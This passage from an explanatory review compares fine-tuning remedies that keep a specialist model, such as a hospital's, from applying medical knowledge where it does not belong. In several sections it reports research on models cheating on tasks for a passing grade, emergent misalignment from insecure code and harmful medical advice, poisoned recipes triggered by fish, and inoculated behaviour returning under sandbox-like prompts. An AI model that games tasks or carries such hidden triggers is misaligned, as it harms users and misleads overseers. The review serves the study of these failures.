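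The target answers need to show the limit, because stating it may not work. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that told a false story, such as Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, while repeatedly warning that it was untrue. The models then answered many questions as if the story were true, although they recognised the claim as false when given the same documents in a prompt. A note in the training data that "host" has this meaning only in medicine might fail in a similar way.

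### When the contrast teaches the wrong cue

Boundary examples teach a model to rely on whatever separates the two kinds of input, which may not be their topic. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird, each beginning with the name Michael and paired with an outdated bird name as the answer. When they added the name Michael to general questions, 8.1% of the answers sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century.

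The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with bird names still in use. The share of nineteenth-century answers to Michael rose to 71.9%, while they remained rare for other names. Adding general instruction data instead did not have this effect. The researchers found that their automatic judge was lenient, so the exact percentages may be too high, but the difference between the names is very large.

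They explain the result with a simple regression model. In the first training set, every request for a bird also contains the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the nineteenth century. It mostly links the period with the request, which is the larger feature, and general questions don't contain one. The added examples contain the same kind of request without the old answers, so the model links the period with Michael instead. On a general question from Michael, the share of the trait that appears is

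L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trait, n_c is the number of contrasting examples, and q measures how closely the two sets of examples match, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures the resistance to linking the trait with the request, and c measures the resistance to linking it with the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 examples that have the trait, L is about 0.03 with no contrasting examples and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched ones. If the 100,000 are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. In a real experiment with the first two mixtures, where the trait was answering in German, the rates were 0% and 72%.

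Boundary examples can use contrast to confine a behaviour to one cue, but the model may learn the wrong one. If every clinical example in a hospital's training data starts with a record number and every ordinary one with a greeting, the model may learn to rely on the record number. It could then treat a complaint about parking as a clinical note because someone had filed it under a patient's number. Developers should use the same layouts for both kinds of example, then put some ordinary test inputs into a clinical layout. If over-application rises on those inputs, the model has learned to use the layout as a cue.

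A model may learn the right cue but apply it too broadly. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. The training set contrasted fish dishes with other dishes, but no example distinguished a fish recipe from a fishing trip. A medical model might similarly learn not to bring up medicine when asked about a party, but still do so when asked about anything that mentions a hospital, such as where to park there.

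### Marking the context

Developers can also add an instruction or tag to the training examples instead of relying on the model to find the cue. They can keep using the tag after training, so that the hospital's software adds "clinical record" to notes from the wards and "general office" to letters. Or they can use a tag only during training, in the hope that an unwanted habit will disappear when the tag is removed, which is called inoculation prompting.

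A small experiment suggests that the first method can work for simple habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer in capitals when its instructions said "You are Alice", in Spanish when they said "You are Bob", and in normal English when they described it as a helpful assistant. The model learned to link each habit with the matching name. A clinical tag is harder to use, because a complaint about a rude receptionist may also mention a missed dose, and a single tag can't be right for both parts.

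Inoculation is less intuitive because the training instruction asks for the behaviour that developers don't want. Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to short maths problems in capitalised Spanish and trained GPT-4.1 on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A model trained without the instruction learned both habits.

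Researchers have suggested that adding an instruction such as "You treat every message as a medical one" makes the habit less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less. The loss formula could explain this. If the model gives the target answer a probability p, each training step raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the target answer treats a message as medical, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.4 to 0.05, so the step raises the score by one-eighth as much.

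In a medical model, inoculation would need to suppress the habit of treating everything as medical while keeping the medical knowledge. Some evidence suggests it can suppress a broad trait and leave a narrow one intact. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but rarely behaved badly elsewhere. However, inoculation can also weaken traits it wasn't meant to suppress. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capital letters, and a similar effect in a medical model would make it under-apply its knowledge more often.

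Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a fault that resembles over-application, in which one topic triggered the wrong answer. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews, using data in which all reviews that mentioned ambience had high scores and all others had low scores. They reversed this pattern in the test data. Training with an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading pattern. Instructions about a different topic worked much worse.

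The instruction's wording matters a great deal. In a test of whether models agreed with a user's wrong answer, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the original model and using the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour. That strength correlated with success in four of five cases, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed in the fifth, where no instruction produced the behaviour before training.

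Relying on an instruction to bring out a behaviour is a problem if the behaviour depends on knowledge that the original model lacks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes traits that instructions could bring out only weakly. An instruction can probably make a general model read "host" in the medical sense, which it already knows, but can't make it use a hospital's private abbreviations before training has taught them.

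### When the behaviour returns

Inoculation may leave the behaviour in place but make it depend on the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could still bring out broader bad behaviour, even though this is the opposite of what the model had learned. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unsafe training examples with an invented word. On one set of questions, the rate of bad behaviour was 0.21 with the default prompt, but 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. Telling the model that the marked condition did not apply often failed to stop the behaviour.

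It may be hard to predict from the wording alone which inputs will act like the tag. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during the inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than shared words or meaning did. The study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and it did not show that the similar state caused the behaviour to return. Still, a developer could use the same comparison to choose ordinary inputs for extra testing.

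Contrasting examples can also strengthen the link between the trained behaviour and its tag. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheated on simple tasks, under an instruction simply to get a passing grade. When all 970 examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that instruction were harmful, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction stayed at 4.5%.

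A strong link of this kind is useful to a developer who keeps using the clinical tag, as long as the software puts the tag on the right inputs. If the developer planned to drop the tag, the link is a hidden fault that many hospital messages could trigger because they resemble the tag. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by varying the instructions on the clean examples. About a quarter of them get a neutral instruction, a quarter get an unrelated statement, and the rest get one of two kinds of negation. A hospital could likewise add headings such as "hospital canteen" and "this is not a clinical note" to its ordinary training examples.

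Testers can check whether the model relies too much on the tag by adding the clinical tag, or a similar heading, to ordinary inputs and removing it from specialist inputs. If over-application rises sharply in the first case, or under-application in the second, the model is following the tag more than the content.

### New facts and known facts

Training examples also differ in how much new information they give the model. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts. They then tested it on 21,036 questions, including 2,732 that the original model had answered correctly under every prompt they tried. They added paraphrases of the new facts to some training sets and facts the model already knew to others.

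They did not find a safe number of new facts. After learning one new fact, the model could no longer answer 5 of the 2,732 questions under any prompt. That number rose to 409 after ten new facts, but was only 314 after 100. The version trained on ten facts gave fewer than half as many different answers as the original model, and "Alençon" alone appeared 9,393 times. It had also stopped declining to answer, which the original model did for 15% of the questions.

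Adding one known fact for each new one gave the lowest overall measure of lost knowledge at 50, 100 and 500 new facts, but the improvement was small. Adding ten known facts for each new one seemed to work even better at 3,000 new facts, but this was partly because the model learned less: it picked up only 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% without any additions. Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact also lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam.

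These results mostly measure forgetting, but Pletenev and colleagues also checked for something closer to over-application: whether the wrong answers came from the new training facts. After training on 500 new facts, with ten known facts for each, the model lost 1,134 of the reliably known answers, and in 22% of those cases it gave an answer from the new facts instead. Developers can run the same check on their own model, since the number of lost answers doesn't show how many the new material replaced. The experiment used only one set of training settings, including ten passes through the data, so gentler training might have done less damage.

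### Introducing the field during pretraining

Specialised pretraining mixes the field's text into the pretraining data. In experiments from March 2026, researchers pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Up to 5% of these came from a collection of 300 million tokens about chemistry, music or mathematical proofs, enough to repeat the collection about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same collection as usual.

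The best models' loss on unseen text from the field was 0.8% to 2.0% lower than with fine-tuning alone. They also forgot less general knowledge, apparently because they already knew the field and needed less fine-tuning. Adding general text to the fine-tuning of an ordinary model did not close the gap. When the collection had only 3 million tokens, however, long training runs repeated the text so often that the model began to memorise it. Memorisation shows up as a rising loss on unseen text from the field.

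These experiments measured skill in the field and forgetting, but not over-application. A model trained on "host" in both clinical notes and party invitations throughout pretraining might keep the two senses apart more easily, but nobody seems to have checked. Few hospitals can afford to pretrain a model, and those that can would still finish by fine-tuning on clinical text. If that text never uses "host" for a person who gives a party, the last stage of training would again lack examples of where the clinical sense doesn't apply.

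## Limiting what the training changes in the model

Besides choosing the training examples, developers decide how far each training step moves the weights, when training stops and which parts of the model may change. Most of these choices need few new examples, so they are easy to try. But researchers have mainly judged them by how much a model forgets, and a model that keeps its general exam scores can still apply specialised knowledge where it isn't wanted, such as when answering someone who is hosting a party.

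### Smaller steps

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Lin and colleagues compared learning rates in two fields where open models perform poorly. In medical calculation, the model works out a result, such as a risk score, from a short patient note. In online shopping, it judges how well a product matches a customer's search. They measured general ability by averaging scores for following instructions, solving arithmetic problems and writing code.

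For medical calculation, they also tried other remedies at two of the rates. The table gives average scores for three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

| Method | Medical, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Penalty on weight movement | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
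| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Less weight on surprising tokens | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the higher learning rate added 2.4 points in medical calculation but lowered general ability by 31 points. Lower rates also gave a better balance between task performance and general ability in online shopping when the target answers included reasoning. When the target was only a label, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one.

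The penalty on weight movement made little difference, which fits the spillover theorem's implication that small weight changes are not enough. The LoRA scores are hard to interpret because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and because one model's general score with LoRA was 12.41% at both learning rates, which suggests a fault in the experiment.

The fourth method, Lin and colleagues' own, multiplies the loss on each token by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model already gives that token and τ is a setting that the method adjusts during training. If τ is 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its loss and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%, unless a minimum weight applies. At the higher rate, this prevented a 12-point loss in general ability and lowered medical skill by less than 2 points. The drawback is that low-probability tokens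 are often the ones worth learning, such as the number in a formula for converting drug doses in the medical data.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) supports the advice on learning rates. The researchers taught a model with 7 billion weights to call software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier ability. The tool test had only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference was equivalent to one question.

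Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by considering gain and retention together. One of their rules is to set a limit on forgetting and pick the run with the largest gain within that limit. A hospital could adapt this rule by choosing the run with the lowest under-application rate among those whose over-application rate is below its limit. It would then need to test that run on new items, because the best of 20 runs will usually score better on the items used to choose it than on new ones.

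### Stopping early

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully in a broad range of situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Research on this problem shows when the effects of narrow training begin to spread, although the problem concerns how a model behaves rather than which knowledge it applies.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained other copies on secure code. They saved the open models at intervals during training. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the latest saved copy that did not behave significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

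Seven runs, from five of the open models, ended in misalignment. In five of them, an earlier copy of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming misaligned. In the other two, the last copy before misalignment had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

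By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. None learned 90% of it before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training and the test, since advice that endangers patients is close in subject to questions about safety and harm. Loss of truthfulness on a separate test was easier to avoid. Stopping early prevented it in four of six cases, while the models still learned at least 90% of the task.

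If the same holds for knowledge, stopping early will protect subjects far from medicine better than it protects words such as "host" and "discharge", where over-application is most likely. The comparison is limited because these models learned to give bad advice, whereas a hospital's notes contain good medicine. The hospital can test whether stopping early works, with little extra work, by saving ten copies of its model during training and measuring both error rates on each. If under-application falls well before over-application rises, one of the copies in between may be good enough.

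### Rewriting surprising text and discarding large updates

Sun and colleagues designed two remedies for priming. One is "stepping-stone" rewriting, which uses a related word to lead up to a surprising one, because surprising words caused the most priming. Their example is a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the fruit a bright red-orange, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate name.

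With invented probabilities, the change might look like this:

| Version | Probability of "red-orange" | Probability of "vermilion" |
|---|---|---|
| "A ripe banana is vermilion" | Not in the text | 0.00001 |
| "A ripe banana is red-orange, or more exactly vermilion" | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Priming appeared when a word's probability was below 0.001, and the probability of "vermilion" is now above that level. A hospital could rewrite its notes in the same way. For example, it could change "The X-ray findings are impressive" to "The X-ray shows a large, obvious abnormality, so the radiologist calls the findings impressive."

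Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming in a subset of their data. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Plain rewording reduced priming less. However, the score counts only the keyword. The rewriting shifted some of the surprise to "red-orange", and the researchers did not check whether the models began using that word in the wrong places instead.

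Their other remedy, "ignore-k", leaves the text alone and cancels the largest weight changes after training:

new weight = old weight + change × m

Here m is 0 for the largest 8% of changes and 1 for the rest. Suppose a model has 25 weights, so 8% is two weights. Training raises two weights by 0.9 and 0.6 and the other 23 by 0.1 each. If the score for "vermilion" in the learned sentence depends equally on all 25 weights, it rises by 3.8. If its score in a sentence about sand depends equally on the two weights with large changes and two of the others, it rises by 1.7. Ignore-k removes the two large changes, which reduces the increases to 2.3 and 0.2. The model keeps 61% of the increase in the learned sentence but only 12% of the unwanted increase in the sentence about sand.

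This example works because it assumes that the largest changes matter most for other sentences. Sun and colleagues don't know whether that is true of real models, and they found the method by accident. They had expected that keeping only the largest 15% of changes would be enough for learning. It was, but the priming remained. Priming fell when they discarded the largest changes and kept smaller ones. Discarding the top 4% had only a mild effect, but discarding the top 8% cut the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96% without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Results were similar for Gemma and Llama.

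The researchers report that the two methods reduce priming scores by 50% to 95%. For a text with a score of 300, that would leave a score between 15 and 150, still well above the neutral value of 1. They applied ignore-k, which removes the largest weight changes, to models that had learned one strange text over 20 steps. In a model trained on a year of clinical notes, those changes may hold much of the medical knowledge. Trying ignore-k requires only the weights from before and after training, so a developer can measure both error rates with the largest 2%, 4% and 8% of the changes removed.

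### A penalty for changing ordinary answers

Developers can add a term to the usual training loss that makes the model pay for departing from the original model's answers on ordinary inputs:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ) + λ Σ KL(p₀(· | u) ‖ p(· | u; θ))

The first sum is the usual loss on the training examples. The second runs over a set of ordinary inputs u, for which p₀ gives the original model's probabilities. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

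KL = Σ p₀(a | u) × log [p₀(a | u) ÷ p(a | u; θ)]

where a runs over the possible answers. In practice, developers calculate it token by token.

For the question about the exhausted party host, suppose the original model gives "a person" a probability of 0.95 and "an organism" 0.05. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.40 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60), or about 0.70. With λ at 1, that adds about as much to the loss as a clinical example whose target answer has a probability of only 0.5. A change to 0.94 and 0.06 would add about 0.001, so the penalty for small shifts is slight.

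The original model supplies the target answers for the ordinary inputs, so nobody has to write them. With LoRA, the developer can get these answers without keeping a second copy of the model in memory, by switching off the added matrices for one extra pass. The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes, so people should still check that model's answers to the questions they use.

Several studies apply the penalty to the training examples instead. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this choice, reporting that a model's divergence from the original on the new task reliably predicted how much it forgot. This relation may not hold generally. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found it on one dataset but often found the reverse on a biomedical one, although with only six measurements for each model and task.

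A penalty on the training examples also works against the change the training is meant to make. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used one while training a model on harmful medical advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 1.6%. But when they tried to teach the model algebra in which the usual signs had swapped meanings, it solved at most 1% of the problems, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. A new meaning for a familiar sign is much like a specialised sense of an everyday word. The penalty did not prevent learning in a more realistic test, on questions in Faroese.

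*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) had less success with a similar penalty in financial and scientific training. A weak penalty left forgetting almost unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the lost ability.

The penalty works better when it covers text from outside the fine-tuning data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applied the penalty to text representing what the model knew before, and found less forgetting than with any other method it compared. Text written by the original model worked as well as real pretraining data. Ordinary training on the same text came close, so much of the benefit may come from the text rather than the penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a weak penalty with general text in LoRA training. Its models learned as much as with standard fine-tuning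 but forgot less than one seventh as much.

These tests measured forgetting, but the choice of text probably matters more for over-application. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that methods using extra data can preserve only the abilities that data covers. A penalty on random web pages would mostly protect answers that were never at risk of over-application. Applying the penalty to questions about party hosts, street residents and football teams is more promising, but no published study appears to have tried this.

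### Separate parts and a router

Developers can instead keep the changes from fine-tuning in a separate part of the model and use that part only when it is needed. In the simplest design, a router, usually a small classifier, turns on a LoRA adapter for clinical questions and leaves it off for the rest, which the original model answers.

A mixture of experts builds the choice into the model. Its "experts" are alternative versions of the MLP blocks, and a router in each layer decides which ones to use and how much weight each gets. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026), in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, converted two ordinary models into this form:

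1. They kept each original block as the general expert and added two copies of it, one for law and one for biomedicine.
2. They trained the routers on 256 examples from each field and 256 general instructions. The loss penalised a router for sending general text away from the general expert, or specialised text to the wrong field's expert.
3. They trained each specialised expert on 393,000 examples from its own field. Only that expert and the routers could change.

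The results for Llama-3.1-8B include two versions that each omit one part of the design:

| Version | Biomedical | Legal | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.2% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 53.9% | 51.6% |
| Full design | 68.4% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| No supervision of the routers | 67.2% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Both specialised experts trained on both fields | 62.3% | 68.0% | 64.3% |

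Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse even at medicine, so its settings were probably poor, which would make the new design look better than it is. The last two rows are more informative. Omitting the supervision lowered Llama's scores by between 0.9 and 2.4 points. It lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 2.3 points in law and 1.2 in general ability but made almost no difference in biomedicine. Keeping each expert to its own field mattered more for Llama's general ability.

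Cao and colleagues also checked whether the routers selected the right expert. After training, routers trained with supervision did so for 90% to 98% of legal and biomedical inputs, compared with 43% to 70% in four other designs without supervision. Three of those four designs came to favour the general expert, selecting it for over 99% of general inputs while becoming less accurate on specialised ones. Their general expert had also been trained on law and medicine, so it no longer preserved the original model's abilities.

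Choosing experts at random would include the right one 67% of the time, because the models use two of their three experts at a time. This also means that at least one specialised expert was always active, though perhaps with very little weight, despite the supervised routers' perfect score on general inputs. The test inputs came from the same collections as the routers' training examples, and differences in format may have made them easy to sort. None of them was a non-medical input designed to look medical.

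A related design starts from a model that already has many experts. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained the model's router to imitate the original router, then gradually froze everything except the experts most relevant to each field. After training on six fields, the model's average general score was still 62.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data lowered it to 55.5%.

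### What a 5% routing error does

Putting specialised knowledge in a separate part of the model can keep it from affecting unrelated answers, but the router then has to decide which inputs need that knowledge. Suppose the hospital in the earlier invented example receives 10,000 inputs a day, 10% of which need medical knowledge, and its router misclassifies 5% of each kind. Each day, it would send 450 inputs to the medical part unnecessarily and fail to send 50 that needed it.

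| | Sent to the specialist model | Sent to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 specialist inputs | 950 | 50 |
| 9,000 ordinary inputs | 450 | 8,550 |

Almost a third of the inputs the router sends to the specialist model are ordinary. In the earlier example, the specialist model over-applied its knowledge on 20% of ordinary inputs and under-applied it on 7% of specialist ones, while the original model did so on 3% and 35% respectively. If the router's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the hospital gets about 347 over-applied answers (90 from the specialist model and 257 from the original) and 84 under-applied ones (66.5 and 17.5). The overall error rate is 4.3%, compared with 6.2% for the original model alone and 18.7% for the specialist model alone.

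But the router may well make its mistakes on the same inputs that the specialist model gets wrong, such as questions about hosts and residents. If the specialist over-applies its knowledge on all 450, the total error rate rises to 7.9%, and the hospital would have done better to use the original model for everything.

A router that misroutes 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of medical inputs has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.29, compared with 2.32 for the specialist model in the example, so it has to be much better than that model at recognising medical inputs. Making the router more cautious sends fewer ordinary inputs to the specialist but more medical inputs to the original model. At the same sensitivity, a router that sent only 1% of ordinary inputs to the specialist would send 17% of medical inputs to the original model.

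Some evidence suggests that models hold the information a router needs. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Couturier and colleagues) found that models' internal states distinguish questions from related fields, and that the fine-tuned model was not always the most accurate one for a question. The second finding is a reason to train a router on which model answers correctly, instead of on the subject alone. Developers could reuse the boundary examples written for fine-tuning to train the router, and they can correct it without retraining either model.

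### Declining questions outside the field

A hospital that wants only clinical answers could train its model to refuse all other questions. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call this scoping. The model must still answer relevant questions as well as before. In the simplest version, the developer fine-tunes it on correct answers to relevant questions and "I cannot answer that" for irrelevant ones, weighting the two losses equally.

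Instructing the model to refuse irrelevant requests was not enough in any of the three model families tested. Fine-tuning gave the best results when the examples of irrelevant requests were varied, but Circuit Breakers did better when they had little variety. Circuit Breakers trains the model so that its internal representations of irrelevant requests no longer resemble the original ones, while those of relevant requests stay close to them. A small classifier that used the model's internal state to decide whether it should answer performed strongly throughout, but sometimes rejected valid questions.

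That classifier is a router that refuses inputs instead of sending them to a second model. In the hospital example above, a perfect classifier would refuse 9,000 inputs a day, many of which the original model could have answered. Refusal makes sense for a tool that should handle only clinical questions, but if staff also need help with letters and rotas, it would be better to route those requests to the original model.

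Refusal doesn't remove the boundary problem either. A model that mistakes a party host for an organism may also mistake the question for a medical one and answer it instead of refusing. Yunis and colleagues tested clearly different tasks, such as judging the tone of a review and summarising an article, so their results don't show how a model would handle such a question.

### The remedies compared

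The table includes the changes to training data and the reweighting of components discussed earlier. An asterisk marks a remedy that nobody appears to have tested on over-application itself. Reweighting is the only remedy without an asterisk, and its test was indirect, since the model only had to label words as jargon. Where the evidence concerns a related fault, the last column lists that fault.

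| Remedy | Cause addressed | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text in the training data* | Constant push | Low | Moderate for forgetting and for traces of the training subject; weak near the field |
| Boundary examples* | One-sided examples, shared weights | People must write and check them | Moderate, from false rules, tool calls and refusals |
| A context tag that stays in use* | One-sided examples | Software must tag every input correctly | Weak: a small test of simple habits |
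| An instruction used only in training* | Constant push | Low | Mixed: suppresses some broad habits, but they can return |
| Known facts alongside new ones* | Shared weights | Low | Weak for forgetting: small gains, one set of settings |
| Field text during pretraining* | Shared weights | Very high | Moderate for forgetting, in small models |
| Lower learning rate* | Possibly shared weights | A few extra training runs | Strong for forgetting |
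| Early stopping* | Any, if the fault appears late | Saving and testing several copies | Mixed for misalignment: often worked after code training, never after medical |
| Stepping-stone rewriting* | Unclear; targets surprising words | Another model must rewrite the text | Moderate for priming by single texts |
| Ignore-k* | Unclear; targets the largest updates | Very low | Moderate for priming by single texts |
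| Departure penalty on ordinary inputs* | Constant push, shared weights | Extra computation and a set of ordinary questions | Moderate for forgetting |
| Separate adapter or expert with a router* | All three, if the router is right | Labelled inputs and extra memory | Moderate for accuracy in clear-cut fields; none for ambiguous inputs |
| Declining out-of-field questions* | None; replaces the answer with a refusal | Varied examples, and the loss of useful ordinary answers | Moderate for clearly different tasks |
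| Reweighting components | Constant push | Labelled examples and access to the weights | Weak: closed about half the gap in one medical model |
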